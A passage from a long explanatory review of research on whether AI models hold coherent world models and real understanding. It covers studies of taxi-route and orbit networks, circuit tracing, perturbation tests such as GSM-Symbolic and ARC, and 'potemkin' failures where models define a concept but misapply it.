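| Routes used in training | Next turn is legal | Current corner decodable | Same corner, same continuations | Valid routes with 10% of turns changed |
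|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 8% |
| Shortest under made-up traffic | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 3% |
| Random wandering | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 100% |

The third column of results shows that all three networks often treated the same corner as two different places, depending on the route there, even though they seem to have learned the city's layout by the usual tests. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that best fitted the directions from the network trained on wandering routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. To check whether occasional mistakes could explain this, they added errors to correct routes at the rate the network made them, and the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

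The study is strong evidence that a network may lack a coherent map even when a location can be decoded from it. It is weaker evidence that a network needs a coherent map to handle unexpected changes. The network trained on wandering routes had a badly distorted map, but it still found valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were changed. Its training had included many strange ways of reaching a destination, while the networks trained on shortest routes had been given almost no examples of detours. An accurate map would have made up for that gap in training, but the first network's varied training let it cope without one.

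### Orbits and the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be because he found that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on mass and distance, and the same law covers falling apples and tides. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict orbits also learns the force law behind them. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

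They then gave the network some examples of the force on each planet and trained it to predict the rest. Newton's law says that $F \propto m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The researchers used a program that searches for formulas to describe the network's answers on five samples of solar systems. It returned five different nonsensical laws. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which leaves out distance. A very simple method that had access to the true masses and positions produced Newton's law on all five samples, so the task was possible.

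Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the experiment's design caused much of this failure. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so at the start of training the symbols for neighbouring intervals were no more related than any other two. After training, a simple probe could recover the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. A network that represents positions this imprecisely can hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

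Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network received. With 100 positions, the dimensions of the ellipse were decodable almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the force was decodable almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Liu and colleagues describe the first network as having Kepler's model and the second as having Newton's. The first network predicted orbits better, so a benchmark of orbit prediction would have ranked it above the network that a physicist looking for the force law would prefer.

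The evidence for Newton's model is weaker than the figure of 0.999 suggests. A planet's acceleration is roughly

$$\frac{\vec{r}_{t+1}-2\vec{r}_t+\vec{r}_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

where $\vec{r}_t$ is its position at time $t$ and $\Delta t$ is the time between observations. A network that retains its two inputs and predicts the next position correctly therefore contains the acceleration almost automatically, and a simple probe can find it. Liu and colleagues did not edit the force inside the network to see whether the predicted path would bend. They think a network with Newton's model would cope better with situations unlike its training, but they offer this as speculation.

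Their reply does succeed on a narrower point. The 2025 failure showed only that one network made excellent predictions without representing forces, not that networks of this kind can't represent them.

### Evidence from larger language models

The Othello, taxi and orbit networks each learned one artificial task, so they may be poor guides to a chatbot trained on much of what people have written. Tests on larger models have found a similar gap between solving problems and representing them consistently. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. It scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency, and the best model scored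 0.53.

The 2025 orbit study included a small test of three more advanced models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet, with the force given for only ten of them, and had to predict the missing values. Most of the results were poor. However, the models were not told that the numbers were forces, so they first had to recognise what they were predicting, which a physics student might also have failed to do.

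Anthropic's researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using circuit tracing, a method they published in 2025. They built a substitute for part of the network out of features, units that each tend to respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. This let them trace which features activated which others in producing an answer, and check the result by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

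One question asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found that "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which then led to "Austin". They also found a direct connection from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", which the model could have learned without the intermediate step. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is evidence that the model used the intermediate step, since changing the state, which appeared in neither the question nor the answer, changed the answer to the new state's capital.

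The model added 36 and 59 in a stranger way, using two paths. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other determined that the last digit must be 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Combining these gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and add the tens. It had presumably learned the explanation from text about arithmetic and the procedure from having to produce right answers. The mismatch shows that a model's explanation is poor evidence about its internal process, even when the explanation describes a valid method and the answer is correct, though it doesn't show that the model can't add.

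Circuit tracing gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the questions they tried, and even those accounts left out parts of the computation. The Dallas result shows that a large model can combine two facts through a meaningful internal step, but it can't show how often models do this.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), by Kumar and colleagues, questions many researchers' assumption that representations improve as models get larger and score higher. It suggests that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network stores one idea in several disconnected pieces, so that correcting one piece leaves the others wrong. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. For example, correcting the temperature in the vaccine store might also change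 the delivery address.

Their main example is a pair of small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. The first came from a website whose visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The second came from ordinary training to copy the finished picture. In the first network, changing one connection could open or close the mouth and leave the rest of the skull intact. In the second, such changes distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to any part of a skull. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent on everything observed and still differ after an intervention.

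The skulls show that a system can produce a perfect output while being disorganised inside. The idea that large language models are like the second skull is a hypothesis. They may differ because a network that draws only one picture gains nothing from storing "mouth" as a separate idea, while a model that has to answer millions of different questions about Texas may gain a lot from storing Texas as a single idea.

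There is still little direct evidence on the newest models. In a blog post also called *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi cites work from 2026 on video-generating networks that trained on mouse clicks and developed a fairly good model of a computer's operating system, including its files. Nayebi takes this as confirmation of the theorems. But a network may generate convincing screens without a coherent model of the operating system, just as one can predict legal turns in Manhattan without a coherent map of the streets. A stricter test would be to save a file by two different routes and check that everything the user can do next is the same.

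### Whether a hidden model adds anything

Someone who holds an ability-based account can object that examining a system's internals is either unnecessary or irrelevant. If an internal model changes what the system does, enough behavioural tests will reveal the change. If it changes nothing, the system is like the person whose brain encodes Newton's law but who commonly misapplies it. Chen and colleagues ask whether requiring a world model to affect behaviour implicitly adopts an ability-based account.

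Defenders of the model-based view can accept that a model the system never uses is not understanding, since the definition of a world model already excludes it. They object to the phrase "enough behavioural tests", because nobody can run every test and people mostly want to know about situations that no test has covered. If researchers find that a system stores one fact in three disconnected places, they can predict that a correction will sometimes fail to spread, and they can say where to look before anything goes wrong. On this view, an internal model matters because it explains why a system succeeds and therefore where it is likely to fail.

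The reply is good in principle, but the studies support it less than they seem to. The taxi networks scored poorly on consistency and also had trouble with detours, but the consistency scores were based on the networks' outputs, not their internals. All three networks scored highly on a probe, which does look inside. So far the taxi study is mainly an argument for better behavioural tests. The 2025 Othello results are also mixed. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with a stronger tendency to rely on the board did better on new tasks about it, but among the five trained designs, the one best at telling boards apart did worst on all three new tasks.

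An experiment could settle the practical part of the dispute. One team would take models with equal scores on a benchmark, use interventions to measure how far each relies on a single coherent representation of the subject, and publish predictions about which models will fail on which unfamiliar tasks. A second team would make its own predictions from behavioural tests alone, with the same amount of time and computing power. If the first team did clearly better across several subjects, its measurements would have revealed something about competence that the scores did not show. If the second team did as well, there would be little reason to require evidence of an internal model before trusting a system.

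Neither result would persuade everyone. Block's machine stores a reply to every possible conversation, so it never fails a conversational test and the two teams would make the same predictions about it. Someone who still denies that it understands must think that how it produces its answers matters in itself, not because it helps predict what the machine will do.

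## Whether scores hold up when the questions change

Unlike Block's machine, real systems make mistakes, and testers can look for them without examining a system's internals. A perturbation test alters a question that a system can answer, in a way that should either preserve the correct answer or change it.

Suppose a baker sells 12 loaves at £3 each in the morning and 8 at £2 each in the afternoon. The takings are £52. If we add that five of the afternoon loaves were smaller than usual, the answer is still £52. If customers instead returned those five loaves for a refund, it falls to £42. A system that repeats the original answer gives £52 for both altered questions, while one that subtracts whenever an extra number appears gives £42 for both. Each gets one of the two right, so a tester who tried only one kind of alteration could miss the problem.

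A wrong answer to an altered question doesn't always mean the system lacks the ability. The alteration may have made the question harder for anyone. Contamination may have inflated the score on the original. Or the test may have an artefact, something in the set-up that stops a capable system from giving an answer that counts.

### School arithmetic with new details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, which gave them 50 tests of 100 questions that differed only in details such as names and numbers. They tested 25 models, most of them small. Gemma2-9B's best and worst results on the 50 tests were more than 12 points apart. Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original problems than on a typical altered set, though GPT-4o's drop was negligible. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than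 changing the names. The researchers suspected contamination, and suggested that the models were matching problems to similar ones in their training data.

The researchers also made some problems longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. The longer versions add a third rate of $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which lowers the cost to $24, and then a 25% discount on bills over $10, which lowers it to $18. The models' accuracy fell as the problems got longer, but people also make more mistakes on longer problems.

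The most telling change was adding an irrelevant fact to the problem. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. On problems of this kind, accuracy fell by more than 65 points for the worst-affected model and by 17.5 for o1-preview, one of the strongest. Several models still did poorly after being shown eight worked versions of the same problem without the irrelevant fact. The added fact doesn't make the arithmetic harder, so these results are better evidence of a missing ability than those from the longer phone-call problems. But Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test people, and schoolchildren also learn to expect that every number in a word problem has a use.

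The result for changed numbers is weaker than it first appeared. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the original models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty. Only eight showed a significant change. The altered problems also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to avoid this. Accounting for the larger numbers removed half of the remaining significant results. Five of the eight models showed no significant change under any of four other prompt formats, including one that asked for a short program instead of worked steps.

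Their analysis also shows that "21 of 25 models" is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 25 models took the same 100 original problems. If those happened to have easy numbers, nearly every model would have done worse on the altered ones. But 100 problems is a small sample, so a difference that isn't significant may still be real. Długosz and colleagues did not retest the problems containing useless facts. Neither study covers the leading models of 2026, but GPT-4o's result suggests that by 2024, changing the numbers had largely stopped lowering the strongest models' scores.

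### Scrambled alphabets

If *abcd* changes to *abce*, then *ijkl* should change to *ijkm*. *Response* (2023) altered puzzles of this kind to test whether GPT-3 was reasoning by analogy or reciting its training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) went further and used alphabets that were reordered or made of symbols. If, for example, the alphabet begins x, l, w, b, k, t, and *xlwb* changes to *xlwk*, then *lwbk* should change to *lwbt*. People did about as well as they had with the ordinary alphabet, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse.

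Testing people rules out the possibility that the altered tasks are simply harder for everyone, but an alteration can still make a task harder for a model without making it harder for a person. Webb and colleagues argued in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the models had trouble counting along an unfamiliar list. GPT-4 solved the puzzles about as well as people when it could write and run code to count, but did as badly as before without code.

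This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the relation between the strings. But GPT-4 on its own is still not as reliable as a person, who can find the next letter in a printed alphabet without writing a program. Whether the failure matters depends on whether the model is being assessed alone or with its tools. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (November 2026) still treats the wider question of relational reasoning as open.

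### Medical questions without the expected answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them. A model that works out what the patient needs should notice that the answer is missing.

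All six models did worse. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, and o3-mini from 96% to 79%. The other four each answered 18 to 26 fewer of the 68 questions correctly. Llama-3.3-70B fell the most, from 81% to 43%.

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on matching patterns instead of reasoning. That is plausible, but the alteration also changes the task. Many medical questions ask for the best next step, and a candidate can often find it by comparing the options. When the best step is missing, the candidate has to decide whether the second-best one is good enough. A doctor might get that wrong too, but the study didn't test doctors for comparison.

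*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* tests models and physicians on questions that present a familiar clinical picture in which the habitual answer is wrong. Models including o1 did poorly compared with physicians and were overconfident. The comparison makes this better evidence of a missing ability, but questions chosen to exploit a model's suspected weakness can't show how often the weakness matters in ordinary practice.

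In another medical study, *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), GPT-5 answered questions about medical images without seeing the images and got 37.7% right. Guessing among five options would give 20%. When the researchers replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones, its score without the images fell to exactly 20%, so it had probably been relying on associations between the questions and their usual options. Some of those associations could be legitimate knowledge, such as which diseases are common. But only the part of a model's score above what it gets without the images can show an ability to interpret them.

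### The Centaur model and the missing instructions

Centaur is a language model that researchers trained further on the results of psychology experiments to predict people's choices. According to Live Science, the training data contained more than 10 million decisions by 60,000 people in 160 experiments, and the original study in Nature reported up to 64% accuracy. Centaur could also predict choices in some tasks outside the training data.

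Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University tested whether Centaur was using its instructions. In one experiment, for example, participants decide whether to plant trees in two gardens and learn from the points they win which trees grow well in each. Centaur normally receives the instructions and a record of what the participant saw and did. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered this input in three ways on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best:

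- They removed the instructions but kept the record.
- They removed everything except the list of choices, such as a series of Js and Is.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, whatever else the text contained.

The researchers reasoned that if Centaur followed its instructions, it should lose its advantage over specialised psychological models when the instructions were removed or when it saw only the list of choices, and it should always choose J when told to. They compared how much probability Centaur and the specialised models gave to people's actual choices. Centaur still beat those models on all four tasks without instructions, and even when told to output J. With only the list of choices, it beat them on two.

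Ignoring the order to output J doesn't prove that Centaur failed to understand it, because Centaur is meant to predict a person's choices, and in the record that person chose both letters. A human observer asked to predict the next choice might sensibly ignore the order too. The results from bare lists of choices are stronger evidence, because the lists contain nothing about trees or points. Centaur must have been using patterns such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices. These may be real features of human behaviour, but a model can predict them without understanding the task.

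On all four tasks, Centaur predicted people's behaviour significantly better with the original input than with the altered versions, so it was using some of the information they left out. But the study's results mean that beating a specialised psychological model does not show that Centaur has understood what the participants were asked to do. Liu and Ding do not reject the general approach, and they recommend testing such models on more unusual inputs.

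### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which used four puzzles and changed only their size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The rules stay the same for any number of discs, but the shortest solution for $n$ discs takes $2^n-1$ moves, so five discs need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

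Apple researchers found that reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well on medium-sized puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size. As the models approached that size, they wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning did not generalise.

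Alex Lawsen objected, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), that the models had to print every move within a limit on how much text they could produce. Some wrote that they were stopping to save space. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, several models wrote one. In the river-crossing puzzles, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Lawsen pointed out that these puzzles have no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and that the Apple team had marked models wrong for failing to solve them.

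Both objections are correct, but they don't explain every failure. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs takes 1,023 moves. Listing them uses roughly 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the models could produce 64,000. The limit does rule out 15 discs, which need 32,767 moves. Claude also failed on a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi appear in many textbooks, so writing one is weak evidence that a model worked out the solution.

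A small, constant error rate is a better explanation for part of the collapse. A single mistake ruins the whole answer, so a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete the five-disc puzzle 97% of the time but the ten-disc puzzle only about 36% of the time. A person working without paper would also fail, but most people would not conclude that the person had misunderstood the rules.

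Later experiments gave mixed results. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that a model could solve river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when the researchers used only solvable ones. The model still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs, even when it could work in stages. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues completed a 20-disc tower, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake by having separate runs of a small model vote on each move. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, so the result shows that the system as a whole can carry out a plan reliably, but not that the model can make one.

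Tests of this kind still need care. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested whether seven reasoning models could tell if a set of logical conditions could all hold at once. One model often ran past its output limit, which cut off some of its answers. Others could score well by answering "yes" too often. The researchers therefore also required every "yes" to include an example that satisfied the conditions, which a computer could check.

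### Three generations of ARC puzzles

Chollet's ARC puzzles change the rule from one question to the next. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after the rule is applied. In one puzzle, every grey shape with a hole might turn red and every solid shape blue. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. A correct grid does not guarantee that the solver found the intended rule. The test puzzles are hidden, so solvers can't rely on remembered answers.

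The first version, ARC-AGI-1, dates from 2019, and language models did poorly on it for five years. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing. It did better than models that simply predicted an answer, which had scored very low, because it reasoned at length about each puzzle before answering.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules or apply a rule differently depending on context. People could still solve them, but OpenAI's public version of o3, which had solved about half of the first set, solved only about 3% of the second. The best entry in that year's competition reached 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the results announced on 4 December 2026, and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen's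 ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) adds that Chen's score came from the hidden part of the test.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the high-scoring systems, which uses an openly available language model and scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several agents separately write programs that might turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid, then run them to see whether they work. Another agent inspects and revises their answers. This lets the system catch a wrong rule before it submits an answer.

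The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then apply what it has learned to harder levels. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that runs it, reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for the best AI systems. Less than six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

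The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. A "provider adapter", set up for one company's models, also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The table gives the latest scores from ARC Prize and Faisal.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
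|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI had raised the problem in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). On one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the gap. But as ARC Prize describes it, the adapter preserves the model's own reasoning, and the model still has to work out each game. A human player who forgot most of their earlier reasoning after every move would do badly too. The higher score is therefore the better guide to what GPT-6 Astra can do when it can remember its work, while the standard score is fairer for comparing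 companies.

People no longer have a clear lead. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also observed it turning the games into compact logical rules, written in its own shorthand, and using them to plan. These rules look like the kind of model Dr Decode wanted, but so far the evidence is what GPT-6 Astra wrote, which may not match its internal process.

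A system that can do little else can also get a high ARC score. Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network on the first version's puzzles in an hour and a half and got 44%. Both results are impressive by Chollet's standard of efficient learning, but neither network could serve as a general assistant. Developers now know the format well, and ARC's organisers have noticed a model using the correct code for the grid colours even though its instructions never mentioned it. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users were complaining of faults in GPT-6.2 Astra, which had just achieved a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

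### What explains the gaps

The competing explanations for a drop in score can be tested. If contamination inflated the original score, the model should do worse on newly written questions of the same difficulty. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote such a set to match GSM8K, and several smaller models scored noticeably lower on it, while the strongest models scored almost the same. If the altered task is harder for everyone, people's scores should fall too. If the set-up caused the drop, a better set-up should restore the score, as happened with ARC-AGI-3 and the larger river crossings. A missing ability is the best explanation only if a gap remains after all these checks.

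Few of the studies made all of these checks. The strongest evidence that models lack an ability comes from the math problems with irrelevant details about kiwis and the medical questions that used physicians as a comparison, but both studies tested models that newer ones have replaced. The drop in scores when numbers were changed may be mostly due to statistical effects and to the new numbers being larger. The tests with scrambled alphabets revealed a real weakness, but it was probably in counting.

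The gaps are usually smaller in stronger models. Adding useless facts lowered o1-preview's score by about a quarter as much as the worst-affected model's, and the two reasoning models lost the fewest points on the altered medical questions. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) found something similar with sentences that nest one clause inside another and describe likely or unlikely events. On hard questions about the most complex sentences, letting Claude reason first raised its accuracy from 18.0% to 58.8% for likely events and from 15.6% to 60.8% for unlikely ones. However, Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on the likely events, so reasoning did not make them less dependent on plausibility.

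A gap can also close because the alteration has become familiar. The kiwi problem has been on the internet since 2024, and any developer can generate thousands like it. A perfect score on those problems would show that a model can ignore a useless fact in a word problem, but not that it can tell which facts matter in a contract. Hidden puzzles guard against this better, until developers have trained models on enough similar ones.

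A stronger experiment would use fresh questions from several subjects, written after the models' training had ended. People who had never seen the test design would alter the questions, changing the correct answer in some cases and preserving it in others. Human volunteers would take both versions, and the organisers would keep only alterations that left people's accuracy unchanged. Each model would get enough room to answer, and would take the test both with and without its usual tools. If the leading models lost no more accuracy on the altered questions than people did, it would be hard to argue that their scores on those subjects depend on familiar wording. If they lost 20 points where people lost none, neither contamination nor a harder task would explain the drop well.

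## Whether models can use the concepts they can define

A student who knows what a haiku is should be able to define it, recognize one among other poems, write one, and repair one that is missing a line. An exam usually tests only one of these skills, and so do most altered versions of its questions. Since 2023, several research groups have asked models to use a single concept or rule in different ways. They have often found that a model defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it. The implications for understanding depend heavily on how often people do the same, which few of the studies measured.

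### Why a short exam works for people

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe how GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, where alternate lines rhyme, but produced words that did not rhyme when asked to write in it. When asked about the result, it seemed to recognise that the words did not rhyme. The researchers argue that no person would give this combination of answers. They call such failures potemkins, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

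Their explanation starts with how we test people. A teacher can't ask a pupil whether each possible poem is a haiku, but doesn't need to, because people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways. A pupil who thinks the syllable pattern is 5-8-5 instead of 5-7-5 will make the same mistake on every example, so a few well-chosen questions will expose it.

To make this exact, let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as poems that might be haiku and statements of what a haiku is. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f:\mathcal{X}\to\{0,1\}$ that gives 1 to every text it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone set $S$ is a smallest set of texts for which

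$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{ for all } x\in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

Anyone who answers the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept in every case. Suppose people misunderstand haiku in only two ways, and a model misunderstands it in a third way that no person would.

| Interpretation | 5-8-5 poem | 5-7-5 poem | 5-7-5 poem with a hyphen |
|---|---|---|---|
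| Correct | No | Yes | Yes |
| Person who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 | Yes | No | No |
| Person who accepts any three lines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model that rejects hyphens | No | Yes | No |

People who make either of the two human mistakes would accept the 5-8-5 poem, so a person who rejects it must have the correct interpretation, which makes that one poem a keystone. The model also rejects the poem, and a teacher would give the model full marks, but it is wrong about every haiku that contains a hyphen, and each of those haiku is a potemkin.

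Let $\mathcal{F}_l$ be the set of interpretations that models might have. An exam built on keystones is a valid test for models if $\mathcal{F}_l=\mathcal{F}_h$, though it is enough that every mistake a model might make is also one a person might make. If models misunderstand in other ways, a high mark still predicts high marks on more questions of the same kind, but it doesn't support the usual inference that the test-taker can do everything else a person could do with the concept. This makes precise the sceptics' objection to giving models tests designed for people.

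*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) compared models' mistakes with students' on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When the smallest model got a question wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer 51.6% of the time, and the largest did so 59.3% of the time. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would give about 33%. So models share many of the students' mistakes, but the argument for testing models with exams written for people holds only if they share nearly all of them.

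### The experiment with 32 concepts

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether AI models could use the concepts they had defined correctly. They chose 12 literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), nine ideas from game theory (such as a zero-sum game) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct.

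| Task | Example | Potemkin rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words are a slant rhyme | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Generate | Write an example about friendship that includes the word "gravity" | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 0.40 | 40% |

The last two columns differ for classification because the researchers doubled the error rate on its yes-or-no questions. Guessing gets half of such questions right, so after doubling, a potemkin rate of 1 means the model did no better than guessing. The researchers left the other two rates as they were. Compared directly, the three published rates therefore suggest that the models made the most errors in classification, when they made the fewest.

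Even 27% is a lot of errors for models that had just given the right definition. But some of the errors may have little to do with the concepts. In the game theory tasks, a model had to invent a game that met extra conditions, such as using no number twice, so it could fail by losing track of the numbers. Taken literally, one of these conditions is impossible to meet for symmetric games, because it requires every payoff to be different, even between players, and two players who choose the same action in a symmetric game get the same payoff. Each model also wrote only one example per concept, so the most striking results, such as Gemini 2.0 failing every generation task in game theory, come from about ten answers each.

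A different problem with the questions on psychological biases is that their answers depend on judgment. The models had to decide whether posts from a Reddit forum, where people ask if they are overreacting, showed a particular bias. An answer counted as correct if it matched what at least two of three psychologists had said. Depending on the model, 31% to 41% of these classifications were wrong, compared with 9% to 27% in game theory, where the answers can be calculated. Some of the extra errors may be cases where a fourth psychologist would also have disagreed with the majority.

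A similar gap appears in mathematics. In *CORE*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to describe the concepts behind algebra textbook exercises it had failed because of conceptual errors. Most of its descriptions were accurate and complete. For example, it correctly stated a theorem about which fractions can solve an equation, but went wrong on a problem that swapped the numerator and denominator. They also found that training can narrow the gap. A small mathematics model gained up to 9.3 percentage points on the textbook's exercises after training on quizzes about the concepts.

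### Whether people can use what they can define

The argument's weakest step is the assumption that people who can define a concept can use it. Students often memorise definitions for an exam without being able to apply them, and others can give examples of a concept but cannot define it. Research on teaching supports this. Srinivas and colleagues (2019), in a conference paper on language in mathematics lessons, describe Shlomo Vinner's argument that students who meet a concept in a task rely on a personal mental picture of it and don't use the definition they learned, or have forgotten it. *Students’ Understanding of the Function Concept* asked college students to define a function and to pick out examples of functions, and found evidence that students in one class did not connect the two.

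If people often define a concept correctly and then misapply it, a definition is not a keystone, and a model that does the same is not showing an inhuman kind of misunderstanding. It may have memorized the definition without learning to use it, as a student might when cramming for an exam. The model would still have a poor grasp of the concept, but that would be no more reason to distrust exams taken by models than exams taken by people.

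Mancoridis and colleagues tried to address part of this objection by making the keystone harder to pass. In a simulation, a model passed only if it defined the concept and also classified several examples correctly. They then checked whether it could answer ten more questions correctly, and found that the larger keystones helped only modestly. However, ten out of ten is a strict standard. A model or person who is right 90% of the time would meet it only about 35% of the time if the errors were independent.

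The researchers also answer the worry that the tasks were too hard by printing examples of mistakes that they believe a person who understood the concept would not make. The examples are persuasive, but the researchers selected them for that purpose. They did not give the tasks to people, so the human error rate is unknown.

A model that can write a good definition may still accept a bad one. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models on definitions that the researchers had falsified. For example, they removed the words "between the user and the system" from a definition of "conversation". In 69 cases, every model accepted the false definition. In another 78, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected. The researchers found that a reasoning model could fill in the missing part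 from its knowledge of the subject without detecting the omission, as a knowledgeable person reading quickly might.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with crowd workers on 13 sets of language tasks, including continuing a dialogue and summarising an article. On ten of the 13, at least one of the models did better than people at writing an answer but worse at choosing the right answer from a list. GPT-4 chose the best summary of an article every time when the other options were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People were accurate in both cases. Nouha Dziri, one of the researchers, told Science News that for people "understanding is a prerequisite" for producing the right text.

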